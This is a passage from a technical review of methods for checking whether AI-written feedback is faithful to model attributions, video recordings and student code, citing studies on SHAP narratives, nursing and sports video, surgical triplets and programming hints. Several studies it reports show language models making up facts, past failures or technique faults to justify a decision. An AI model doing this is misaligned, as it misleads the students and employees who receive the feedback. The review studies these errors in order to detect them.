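Some of these errors came from the language model following the usual associations of a feature. In the credit data, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, as did a credit history labelled "critical". Both sound like signs of higher risk, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes a text from another credit-risk system that also failed to match the attributions supplied with it. In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found a similar influence when they reversed every sign in the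 table before the models wrote their texts. If the models had followed the table, almost no signs would have matched the original ones, but 15% to 31% did because the models changed implausible directions back to plausible ones. In the student data, they did this most often with past class failures, which the altered table presented as helping a student to pass.

Other errors arose because the models had to justify the decision. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large were the two models that invented past difficulties for students who had not failed a class. The attribution for past failures was favourable, so the check records a sign error. It may not record a value error, because a phrase about past challenges contains no number to compare with zero.

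GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might reflect a lack of confidence. It had replaced the employee's own value with the most common value among people who received a favourable decision, then based its explanation on that value.

### Why the errors fall unevenly on social groups

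A language model that makes the same mistake about everyone with a certain feature value can still harm some groups more, because that value may be more common in those groups. In the employee data, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. About 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the text gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

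To test whether the model was reacting to group membership itself, Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only an employee's stated age group. When they relabelled younger employees as older, accuracy on the sign of the top feature's attribution fell only from 34% to 32%. Among employees who really were older, it was about twice as high. The difference therefore came from the work histories, not the age label.

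Hiding someone's sex or age from the language model will therefore not fix such errors, and it can make matters worse. GPT-4o mini invented a value for employees with outside offers in 6 of 38 cases when it could see these characteristics and in 20 of 38 when it could not. Using a more accurate model helps more. The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or between versions of the prompt, and none involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

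The student data shows a similar pattern. Students in poor health were more likely than others to have three favourable top features and still face remedial classes (44% versus 25%), so they were at greater risk of being given invented reasons. Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83% for them and 92% for students in good health.

The same could happen in clinical training. Suppose shorter students hold their hands lower, and the upstream model does not penalise this. A language model that treats a low hand as a fault would wrongly criticise shorter students more often, even if it had no data on height. Average accuracy would not reveal this, so developers would have to compare error rates across groups of students, or at least across ranges of each feature.

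### When the extractor misreads

The extractor is a language model too, so it can misread a correct message. Language models tend to favour text from their own family, so Van den Bulck and colleagues used Grok 4.20 from xAI, whose models had written none of the texts. They checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of top features and one missed probability. Each form has many entries, so the error rate per entry was well below 1%.

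For a system that checks whole messages, the extractor's error rate per message matters more. With 100 messages, a measured rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. When the writing model makes few errors, many of the alarms will be false. If 40 of 1,000 messages contain an error and the extractor misreads 6% of messages, the system could flag up to 58 correct messages along with the 40 faulty ones.

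Vague wording causes some of the misreadings. In an example from He and Martens, a text about a football team discussed four features in the right order. It said that one feature "slightly" improved the team's chances and the next gave a "minor" boost, without making clear which mattered more. The extractor reported a rank error, although a human reader could reasonably have accepted the text. The problem went away when the writing model called a feature "the second most impactful" instead. In another text, a language model introduced the least important of the four features with "most critically". The sentences were in the right order, but the extractor ranked that feature second, as many readers would have done.

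Repeating the extraction can also change the result. He and Martens ran the same 100 texts through the check more than once at the lowest randomness setting, and counted 31 faulty texts in one run and 30 in others. They then had five language models extract each form and took the majority answer for each entry. This improved the measured results for four of the five models they tested, but required five times as many extractions.

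Missed errors are harder to count than false alarms, since nobody reviews the messages that pass. Van den Bulck and colleagues rely on the 2024 finding that the extractor missed none of the 60 faulty texts, but those texts were easy to catch. A study by Arunkumar V gives some reason for caution. Its extractor and the human labels led to the same verdict on 95% of 200 hand-labelled explanations, but eight of the nine disagreements were explanations that passed with the extractor and failed with the human labels. That study measured something other than SHAP faithfulness, but it also relied on a language model to extract features from text.

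Most of this evidence comes from one university in Antwerp. Martens is an author of the 2024 paper, the study with He and the study with Van den Bulck, and all three used similar tables of personal or sporting data. None tested the extractor on features computed from a person's movements, where several measurements may have nearly the same plain-language description.

### What leaves nothing to compare

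The check can't detect when a message leaves out a feature. If the message in the suctioning example had been only "You suctioned for 18 seconds, and this counted most against you", it would have scored 100% for rank, sign and value without mentioning the sideways movement. A separate check for omissions is simple when the developer knows which features the message should cover, because code can look for each one on the form. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this and found that the models included 94.3% to 99.9% of the top three features.

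Those rates depend on a prompt that lists the three features and asks for all of them. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) found much worse results in intensive care when it compared 14 language model explanations with SHAP values. Thirteen matched the direction of the predicted risk, so a reader who checked only the direction would have approved them, but only seven mentioned any of the most influential features.

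The check also doesn't cover invented reasons. For example, the form has no entry for the warning that a low hand could tire student S04's arm. The prompts often encourage such reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the models to suggest why each feature might have mattered, and added a fourth entry to the form for these assumptions. They had no table to check the assumptions against, so they tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "exercise is healthy".

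This worked when the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to be less reasonable, since perplexity rose for 42 of them. It failed on the texts that models wrote from the reversed tables. For two of the four models, these texts had lower perplexity than the normal ones, probably because the models had found plausible-sounding reasons for the false directions. He and Martens later tried the measure again, found it uninformative and dropped it.

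An explanation can also cite a feature that the upstream model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the language models each student's health rating and stated in the prompt that the prediction had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its texts to students in poor health and in 2% of its texts to the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome. When the researchers changed only the health rating, from good to bad, the share of texts mentioning health rose from 2% to 44%.

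Health had no attribution, so a claim about it could not get a rank or sign wrong. Such a claim can even raise the value accuracy score, because the study counted correctly stated health ratings towards it. The researchers found the problem by counting how often each excluded characteristic appeared and then reading the texts. A developer could automate the first step by flagging any feature on the form that is missing from the attribution table. The arithmetic audit in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) is stricter about numbers, requiring every figure in the text to come from the breakdown of the prediction.

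Finally, the formula can give a vague message a higher score than a specific one. If the message in the suctioning example had described the suction time as "short" instead of "13 seconds", the extractor would have left that value empty. Value accuracy would have risen from 1/2 to 1/1, although the student would still have received the wrong impression. This matters most when a system automatically rewrites messages until they pass, because deleting a wrong number can make a message pass just as correcting it can. The suctioning study's instruction not to name features makes the text hard for a person to check, and it could also leave an extractor with nothing to fill in.

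*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) includes one way to measure vagueness. Its code compared structured lists of claims with stored evidence but did not check the prose. The researchers therefore showed the prose alone to another language model and asked whether the importance of a certain feature had risen, fallen or stayed the same, with a fourth option if the text was unclear. A suctioning check could let the extractor mark any sign or rank as unclear, and report how often it did so alongside the accuracy.

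## Checking statements about technique against video

If the attribution table lists the wrong elbow, a message that repeats the mistake will still match the table, so someone has to check the message against the recording. Phan and colleagues did this, but they don't explain how they divided up the text, how many people judged it or what counted as a match. Researchers working on sports commentary and clinical examinations have dealt with most of these details, and an instructor can combine their methods into a usable procedure.

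### From a paragraph to claims that a reviewer can judge

The reviewer first splits the message into claims. *StreamCoach* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with coaches' spoken comments on basketball, soccer and bouldering videos. Each claim covers one phase of a movement, is labeled positive, negative or neutral, and has separate fields for what the athlete did, what effect this had and what the athlete should do instead. A reviewer can usually check only the first field against video. The warning about student S04's tired arm would go in the second field.

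Splitting feedback into claims can introduce errors. Liang and colleagues used a language model to do this. In one case, the coach said that a climber was putting pressure on her right toe, but the extracted claim was about her left. In another, the coach said that a soccer player's slight backward lean didn't need changing at this stage, but the system labelled it as a fault and recommended a correction. Reviewers should therefore keep the original sentence next to each claim.

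The next step is to mark which claims can be checked against the video. A large share of them may not be checkable. In *AI-Assisted Competency Assessment from Egocentric Video in Simulation-Based Nursing Education*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded nursing students through camera glasses during a simulated patient encounter. The instructors' rating form listed 23 expected behaviours, but the researchers counted only 11 as observable on video. The table applies this step to four claims from an invented feedback message about suctioning.

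| Claim | Can the video settle it? | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Your right glove touched the bedside table | Yes, if the table is in the frame | 0:14 to 0:16 |
| You did not disinfect the catheter | Only if the hands and catheter stay in view | The whole period in which disinfection was due |
| You took longer than experienced nurses to refit the airway | Yes, with recordings of those nurses | 1:02 to 1:09, and the same step in the other recordings |
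| You pushed the catheter in too hard | No | Nothing |

The time intervals in the last column let a second reviewer watch the same few seconds and catch feedback that assigns a real movement to the wrong step. Liang and colleagues' software looked for each movement in the eight seconds before the coach paused the video. It searched two camera views separately and returned the first and last frame of the movement, or nothing if it couldn't find one. The software kept the interval from the main camera if the two intervals overlapped for at least half of the total time they covered, or if their start and end times both differed by no more than a quarter of a second. Otherwise, a model examined both views again and chose one interval or neither. Two human reviewers could use the same rule to decide whether they mean the same event.

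Experienced athletes audited a tenth of the recordings. They found 88.3% of the intervals accurate to within half a second and agreed with 94.8% of the positive and negative labels, but 6.2% of the content wasn't supported by what the coach had said. Finding the right moment was fairly easy because a coach had already paused the video near it. AI-written feedback often gives no time, and the movement it describes may never have happened, so the reviewer has to search the whole step.

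Two people should judge each claim without seeing each other's answers, choosing one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or can't tell. Without the "can't tell" option, a reviewer who can't see the student's hand has to guess. In *SiMing-Bench*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure for videos of medical students performing resuscitation. They collected 233 videos and excluded 33 because important stages were missing or hidden. Two physicians independently scored every step in the remaining 200 against an examination checklist, and the researchers had disputed steps re-examined jointly. Only 65 step scores, about 1%, needed re-examination.

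### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of claims on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. If nearly all the claims are true, two people who approve almost everything without watching the video will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance if each reviewer kept their own overall approval rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

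Suppose that two reviewers judge 50 claims, all of them visible.

| | Second reviewer: supported | Second reviewer: contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: supported | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| First reviewer: contradicted | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

They agree on 44 of the 50, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.88. By chance, both would say "supported" with probability 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.547 and "contradicted" with probability 0.24 × 0.28 = 0.067. This makes *p<sub>e</sub>* 0.614, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.69.

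Now suppose the feedback is better and the reviewers find fewer errors. Both approve 43 claims, both reject one, and each rejects three that the other approves. They still agree on 44 of 50, but chance agreement rises to 0.853 and kappa falls to 0.18. The reviewers agreed on only one of the seven claims that either of them rejected, so a developer should not rely on their count of errors. Developers should report the table as well as kappa, because a low kappa can mean either careless reviewing or very few errors to agree on. The physicians in Huang and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.732 even though so few scores needed a second look, which can happen when most students get the same score on a step.

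Their study used weighted kappa, which suits ordered scores such as 1 to 5. Under quadratic weighting, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Kappa from a small sample is also imprecise. For the 50 claims in the table, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.92, and it would be wider if several claims came from the same message. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.708, but their second rater saw only three videos. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are true, because two reviewers watching from the same bad angle can make the same mistake.

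### Claims that are hard to settle

No single moment in a video can show that something did not happen. To judge "you did not disinfect the catheter", the reviewers have to agree on when disinfection should have taken place and then watch that entire period. One clear view of the student wiping the catheter contradicts the claim, but to support it the reviewers need to see the hands and catheter throughout. If the student's back hides the hands for four seconds and a quick wipe takes three, the reviewers should answer "can't tell". This will frustrate instructors, since a missed safety step is often what they most want to know about.

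Words such as "consistently" and "repeatedly" need a number. Before watching, reviewers could agree that "consistently low" means below a certain point on the mannequin for at least 80% of the step. When they count events, they also need a rule for whether they counted the same ones. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) pairs each reported event with at most one real event, and only if their times are close enough. Someone who reports one glove change twice therefore gets credit for it only once. The study found that video models fail at simple event bookkeeping, so a person should do this counting for now.

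Checking a comparison with experts requires recordings of several experts, preferably filmed from the same camera position, because one nurse may work differently from the next. Reviewers can easily test "You took longer than experienced nurses" with a stopwatch and these recordings, but they can test "You moved less confidently" only if they agree on a visible sign of confidence.

When a video hides the hands, the cause is usually where the camera was placed. In *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation*, Tanin, Chen and colleagues (2026) piloted three cameras and three positions before filming nurses changing the dressing on a central line, a catheter in a large vein. After checking how often the hands blocked the view of important actions, they placed the camera in front of and above the nurse, tilted 50 to 60 degrees downward to show the hands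 and the whole sterile field. They also rejected a camera with a resolution of 1280 × 720 because it blurred the print on the packaging, so a reviewer might not be able to tell which swab the nurse had picked up.

Video cannot show how hard a hand is pressing. Speed doesn't indicate force, since a fast movement can be gentle and a slow one forceful. Video can sometimes show depth, for example if the catheter has markings and the camera is sharp enough to show the last one outside the airway. Claims about force, and about depth when the video doesn't show it, need a sensor in the mannequin. Reviewers should mark these claims as "can't tell", however plausible they sound.

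### Surgical feedback built from triplets

Developers can make this work easier by restricting what the language model writes about. *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2026) used triplets of an instrument, an action and a target tissue, such as a grasper gently pulling back the peritoneum (the lining of the abdomen). If a sentence comes from a triplet, a reviewer knows which three things to look for.

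The researchers built their vocabulary from 4,210 remarks that trainers made to trainees during 33 robot-assisted operations. GPT-4o extracted triplets of instrument, action and tissue from the transcripts, leaving a part empty if the trainer hadn't mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then grouped wordings with similar meanings, such as "buzz", "burn" and "coagulate". After the researchers dropped the rare groups, the 1,107 different action phrases were reduced to 21 categories, alongside 7 categories of instruments and 11 of tissues.

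They then trained a model to predict the triplet from a ten-second clip, using the images, the tracked motion of the instruments, and a description of the operation and the current task. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a clip in a category higher than a clip outside it, which is 0.5 by chance. The best version reached 0.74 for instruments, 0.79 for tissues and 0.63 for actions. It therefore did only moderately better than chance on actions, which matter most for feedback on technique. GPT-4o received the predicted triplet with a few examples and wrote one to three sentences of advice.

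The researchers used another GPT-4o prompt to compare the advice with what the trainer had said and rate its fidelity from 1 to 5. A 1 means the opposite action or an unsafe one, such as cutting a vein that the trainer wanted secured. A 2 means a different action, a 3 means the right general action with details missing or added, and a 5 means a complete match. The researchers regard 3 as the lowest acceptable score.

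| What GPT-4o received | Mean score | Scored 3 or higher | Scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and context | 2.17 | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Triplet added | 2.23 | 25.1% | 1.7% |
| Triplet and context | 2.33 | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| The same, confident predictions only | 2.44 | 42.0% | 2.9% |

The triplets helped, but most of the advice remained below the admissible level even in the last row. That row covers only the 307 of 1,405 clips for which the triplet model was confident. Some of the last improvement may come from these clips being easier, so the rise from 2.17 to 2.33 is the better estimate of what triplets add.

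The scores also don't measure whether the advice was true of the video, because the judge saw the trainer's remark but not the footage. If GPT-4o correctly noticed a problem that the trainer hadn't mentioned, it would get a low score. The triplets have a similar limitation, because the researchers extracted actions that the trainer wanted the trainee to perform. The prompt to GPT-4o then presented the predicted triplet as an "observed event". A trainer who says "pull back on the peritoneum" may be speaking to someone who isn't doing it, so a reviewer can't treat the triplet as a record of what happened.

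The triplets also can't record negation, so "don't buzz the ureter" and "buzz the ureter" produce the same triplet. GPT-4o gave opposite or unsafe advice in 37 of 1,365 cases, and in 31 of these the trainer had told the trainee to stop or not to do something. A "do not" marker would help. A checker that reduces feedback to triplets would need one too, or it would pass "you did not disinfect the catheter" whenever the student did disinfect it.

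Nasriddinov and colleagues tested the automatic judge by having two people score 30 examples. Kappa was 0.82 between the judge and the people's average score, and 0.70 between the two people. But the interval around the 0.70 runs from 0.17 to 0.92, so we can't tell from this sample whether the judge was as consistent as a person.

### Invented faults in exercise videos

Exercise videos offer a simpler test because they show one person, usually in clear view. In *FormCoach* (Zuo, Delmas and colleagues, 2025), experts watched 1,700 pairs of clips, each showing a user and a reference performance of the same exercise, and wrote one correction of fewer than 15 words for each pair. Eleven models then did the same task. GPT-4.1 compared each model's correction with the expert's and recorded whether the model had reported a fault that wasn't there.

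The judge found an invented fault in 74% of the corrections by GPT-4.1, the best of the eleven models, and in 97% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are probably too high. The judge had no video and only one short note from the expert, so it could have counted a real fault as invented because the expert had mentioned a different one. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own corrections, which may have made its results look better relative to the other models'.

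The rate of missed faults is less clear. Zuo and colleagues report 58.2% accuracy for GPT-4.1 and interpret this as finding a little over half of the faults. But the judge rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and the percentages appear to be average ratings divided by five. On that scale, 58.2% is an average rating of 2.9, close to "partially correct", and a model that missed every fault would still get 20%.

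In the paper's example, the expert told a person doing squats to spread their feet and push their knees outward. GPT-4.1 gave the same advice, but two other models told the person to keep their back straight, a common tip for squats. Such advice sounds as if it is based on the video, but a model could write it from the name of the exercise alone, and many of the invented faults may arise this way. All the models did better on simple upper-body movements, such as shrugs, than on burpees and pull-ups, in which body parts hide one another and the posture changes quickly.

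### Newer models in 2026

Two studies from April 2026 asked models to judge technique rather than write about it, which is closer to what a checker does. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) showed models a fitness video and one guideline, such as "keep your back straight", and asked whether the person had followed it. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each possible answer, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52%, and the best model, a version of Qwen3-VL, scored 57%. Gemini scored 60% when the researchers cropped the video to show only the person.

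In several of the researchers' tests, the models judged far more movements to be correct than actually were. Their answers also changed with the wording of the guideline, such as when it described a bad posture instead of a good one. To remove both influences, the researchers showed the models two videos and asked which was better. The models still scored only 47% to 55% on the fitness videos, where guessing gives 50%. With pairs of still images, however, Gemini chose correctly 80% of the time. This suggests that a claim about posture at one moment is easier to check automatically than a claim about a movement.

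In clinical skills, the gap between models and people was wider. Huang and colleagues gave 12 models the resuscitation videos and the physicians' checklist. Kappa with the physicians' agreed scores was 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and 0.018 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers cut the videos into steps, so that the models no longer had to find the right moment, the best kappa was still only 0.075. The difficulty seems to be in judging the step, which often depends on what the student did earlier.

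The newest results come from November 2026, when Liang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol on 268 sports recordings. They also trained a much smaller model, StreamCoach. A model got credit if it criticised or praised the athlete within two seconds of an expert doing the same.

| Model | Experts' criticisms matched | Experts' praise matched |
|---|---|---|
| StreamCoach | 65% | 61% |
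| Gemini 4 Argon | 46% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 18% |

These rates count any criticism made at the right time, even of the wrong body part, but not a correct criticism made three seconds late. A separate score for content, which gave zero for every expert comment that the model failed to match in time, averaged 1.49 out of 5 for StreamCoach and 0.68 for Claude Opus 5.5. The general models had the advantage of seeing the whole video before they wrote, whereas StreamCoach had to comment as the video played. Training on coaches' comments evidently helps a good deal. The study doesn't report how often the models invented a fault, so it can't show whether the high rates of invented faults in FormCoach have come down.

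### Using a second video model as the checker

The main reason to automate these checks is to save time. According to Tanin and colleagues, Houston Methodist Hospital evaluates about 2,000 nurses on dressing changes each year. In an earlier project there, instructors reviewed recordings of procedures and found this more burdensome than watching in person. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on each of 2,000 recordings, the work would take about 670 hours in total. A video model could check every message the same day.

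There is some evidence that a model could check technique against video well. In *REMEDY* (2026), GPT-4o and human raters judged whether 450 AI-generated videos of medical procedures met a strict clinical standard, and they disagreed on only 2. That count doesn't correct for chance, though. If almost all the videos failed, a judge that rejected every video would also have agreed with the human raters on almost all of them. On finer questions, such as the quality of technique, GPT-4o's scores differed from the human raters' scores, but the raters also differed among themselves.

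The stronger objection is that a second model may miss the first model's errors, because video models tend to go wrong in the same direction, by reporting what usually happens. *Video-Index* (2026) found that reliance on such expectations was the largest category of error on 30 of the 35 video benchmarks for which it had detailed error labels, with a median share of 54.6%. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were choices of the usual order of a procedure, compared with 2.6% for people. When the video was blank, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the feedback in the suctioning study, correctly declined to answer for 9.3% of the ten-second videos and 1.0% of the 45-second ones.

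An invented example shows how a bias shared by the writing model and the checker weakens a check. A writing model produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A checker that misses 30% of false claims, regardless of type, would leave 30 in the feedback. But suppose that 60 of the false claims describe things that normally happen in the procedure, and that the checker has the same bias toward them as the writing model. If it accepts 90% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40, it will leave 62. The developer may not notice, because the same checker could do very well on a test with randomly inserted errors. A fair test uses false claims that the writing model produced and that people found by watching the video.

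Choosing a checker from another company may not solve the problem, because Monte e Freitas and colleagues found the tendency to answer "correct" in models from three developers. A checker with this tendency would approve unearned praise and reject valid criticism. No study here measures how often a writing model and a checking model make the same mistake about the same clip of a learner, so the size of the effect in training feedback is unknown.

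A checker can be made less dependent on the feedback text if a model describes the video before any model sees that text. The coach in *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which helps people learn to walk with a robot guide dog, uses a design that a checker could adopt. One model describes an image from every half-second of video, using fixed fields such as the user's position and the state of the door. A language model then works only from these timed descriptions. Eight judges rated the factual accuracy of the coach's feedback at 3.59 out of 5, compared with 3.26 when a model received the whole video and a simple prompt. Most of the gain came from the structured prompt, which scored 3.50 with the whole video, and the test covered only ten videos.

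Software can also choose which claims people should review first. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested scores that estimate how reliable each answer about a video is. The new scores averaged about 12% to 15% better than the original ones on a measure of how few errors remain as the least reliable answers are set aside. But on one of the two test collections, two of the scores made the ranking worse in 17 and 22 of 90 trials, respectively. This didn't happen when the researchers first tried the scores on a labelled sample of the same kind of video and used them only if they helped.

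A training programme that has followed the manual procedure already has such a sample. It should expect results to vary by task, even with the same model. Liang and colleagues had a model describe athletes' movements in moments that an earlier attempt had left blank. The descriptions were accurate 97.5% of the time in bouldering and 95% in soccer, but only 25% in basketball. A nursing school that has tested a checker on suctioning would therefore have to test it again before using it for dressing changes.

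## Checking feedback against code, transcripts and patient records

Program code, transcripts and patients' notes are already text, so software can search them for a quotation and a language model can judge whether a passage supports a claim. A computer can also run the code to see what it does. Checking feedback against video is harder to automate because software first has to work out what the pictures show.

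In an invented example, a student's program should add up a list of prices, but its loop, `for i in range(len(prices) - 1)`, leaves out the last one. The student gets this AI-written feedback: "Your loop, `for i in range(len(prices) - 1)`, stops one item early, so 4, 5 and 6 add up to 9." A text search can confirm that the quoted line is in the program. A language model or someone who knows Python can judge whether that line makes the loop stop early. Running the program on 4, 5 and 6 shows whether the total is 9.

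### Matching quotations

Software can match a quotation by searching the source evidence for the same characters. This needs no language model and gives the same answer every time, but the developer must decide how much difference to allow. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could support clinical answers with quotations from practice guidelines. They accepted exact copies, copies that differed only in details such as capital letters, minor symbols or formatting, and copies with an ellipsis in the middle.

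These allowances suit guidelines better than code. In Python, `Total` and `total` are different names, and indentation determines which lines a loop repeats. In a transcript, an ellipsis can replace the word "not".

An exact quotation can still mislead, because a match shows only that the words occur in the record. If a trainee doctor says "I should have asked about allergies", feedback that praises the trainee because they "asked about allergies" will pass the check. An accurate quotation credited to the wrong speaker will also pass, unless the software compares the names too.

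### Removing the quotation but keeping the diagnosis

How the software handles a failed match matters as much as the match itself. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (Wang, 2026) examines 136 cases in which a student's code failed at least one test in an introductory course. A language model wrote four messages for each case, 544 in all. The shortest prompt contained the task, the code and the failed tests. Others added the student's recent attempts, the rest of the program, or an estimate of how likely the student was to keep failing. Each message had to include an observation based on the evidence, a next step and a way for students to check their own work, and could also quote the code exactly.

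The software found exact matches in only 16 messages. It sent the other 528 through one round of repair, but the final count was still 16, so the repair apparently produced no new matches. The software then removed the 484 references it still couldn't verify.

The software deleted the optional excerpt but kept the diagnosis that the excerpt was meant to support. After the repair and the deletions, 519 of the 544 messages still contained all the required parts, including the diagnosis. At least 459 messages kept a diagnosis with no verified code to support it, even if all 25 incomplete messages were among those that had lost a reference. The software flagged those 25 for human review because they were missing required parts, not because their diagnoses were in doubt.

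Wang calls source verification the central quality-control mechanism and argues that claims about specific code need a traceable source. The experiment applied that rule only to the excerpts, not to the claims, which could leave a student worse off. Suppose a student's loop is correct, but the feedback reads "Your loop stops one item early" and includes a quoted line that the student never wrote. The unfamiliar line gives the student a reason to doubt the feedback. If the software removes it, the student sees only the false claim and may spend a long time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

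A failed match doesn't prove that the diagnosis is false, because the model may have copied a real line with different spacing or described it in words. The study doesn't show how many of the 459 diagnoses were right. Wang never ran the students' code, and the human ratings are for an older set of 544 messages about the same cases. The 95% completeness rate measures form. Repair increased the number of complete messages from 475 to 519 but added no verified references.

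The very low match rate is probably due in large part to the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 11 of 14 models supplied an acceptable quotation for more than 90% of their claims. A larger model would probably lose far fewer references, but the developer would still have to decide whether to remove a claim when its quotation is removed.

### Running the code

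Running a program can settle claims that a text search can't. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) describe a program that should print 1 if a word reads the same in both directions and 0 if it doesn't. A student's version printed 1 for "hq". According to the AI-written explanation, the student's code reversed the original list of letters instead of a copy, so it compared the list with itself.

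A computer can test both parts of this feedback. Running the program on "hq" confirms the wrong output. If the only change is to make the code reverse a copy, the program prints 0, which supports the stated cause. Reviewers of a suctioning video can't test a cause this way, because they can't replay the procedure with the student's hand ten centimetres higher.

The result depends on the quality of the tests. One exercise in the study had a single test case, which a faulty repair could pass by luck. A test case can also be wrong, which misleads both students and the software. Running the code also can't show whether a hint is clear or gives away too much.

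### A weaker model plays the student

Phung and colleagues tried to estimate whether an explanation would help someone. Their system ran the student's program and recorded the first test it failed. GPT-4 then wrote ten possible repairs, and the system kept the one that passed all the tests with the fewest changes. GPT-4 used the failed test and the repair to write a detailed explanation of the fault and a one-sentence hint for the student.

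Before releasing the hint, the system asked GPT-3.5, a weaker model, to repair the program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. If *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of successful repairs without the explanation, *n*<sub>2</sub> is the number with it, and *n* is 10, the system released the hint only if

$$\frac{n_2}{n}\ge\frac{n_1}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\frac{n_2}{n}\ge 0.50\ \text{ or }\ \frac{n_2}{n}\ge\frac{n_1}{n}+0.25\right)$$

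In the "hq" case, successes rose from 2 to 6, so the student would have received the hint. In another case, GPT-4 misdiagnosed a program that merged two words, and successes fell from 8 to 0. The system tried twice more, rejected both attempts, and gave no hint. Phung and colleagues suggest that a human tutor could then take over.

A hint can pass this rule even if its explanation doesn't help, for example when GPT-3.5 succeeds eight times out of ten both with and without it. GPT-3.5 also had instructions to stop and reply "Explanation is bad" if anything in the explanation seemed incorrect or too confusing. A score of 0 could mean that the explanation misled the simulated students, or that GPT-3.5 rejected it. In the second case, the check works partly like an ordinary language model grader.

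Two people rated the hints for 79 real student programs. They counted a hint as good if it was correct, useful, easy to understand and didn't give away too much. The table shows numbers of hints, converted from the published percentages. Some numbers include a half because they are averages of the two raters' counts.

| Type of exercise | Programs | Without the check: good / bad | With the check: good / bad | No hint |
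|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithms | 25 | 20.5 / 4.5 | 18 / 1 | 6 |
| Regular expressions | 24 | 22 / 2 | 20.5 / 0.5 | 3 |
| Data analysis | 30 | 28 / 2 | 21 / 1 | 8 |

With the check, at least about 95% of the released hints in each group were good, compared with about 92% of the human tutors' hints. The check was most useful for basic algorithms, where it removed most of the bad hints and withheld few good ones. In data analysis, it prevented about one bad hint and withheld about seven good ones. The numbers are small, and the two raters had also written the human tutors' hints, although neither rated their own.

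Using GPT-4 as the simulated student made the check worse. For basic algorithms, the share of released hints that were good fell from 94.7% to 84.8%, because GPT-4 often repaired the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, so a developer repeating the method today would need a model that often fails without help. The system tested the detailed explanation, which the real student never saw. Testing the hint itself worked less well overall, because a single sentence changed the simulated students' results less.

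The simulated student doesn't seem to have become a standard release check. Some of the same researchers later tried AI hints in a course with 102 students, described in *Plan More, Debug Less* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Their system still ran the student's program and used a repaired version to write debugging hints, but the paper describes no simulated student. Instead, the researchers told students that the hints might not always be correct. The system in *Closing the Loop* (2025) also runs the code, and it lets students pass a request on to an instructor.

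Simulated students now appear mostly in research that compares tutoring systems. *DebugTA* (2025) uses one to measure the quality of debugging suggestions. In *IntelliCode* (2025), simulated learners succeeded on 89.1% of the tasks for which they asked for hints, compared with 52.4% overall. Both *IntelliCode* and *BEAGLE* (2026), which compares five tutoring strategies, warn against treating such results as evidence about people. A closer successor is a 2025 study by Worden and colleagues, summarised in *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review by Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues (2026). The study had GPT-4 verify AI-written explanations. This check removed error-prone explanations and students' learning outcomes did not decline, but it relies on a model's judgement instead of a trial repair.

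### Testing whether a passage supports a claim

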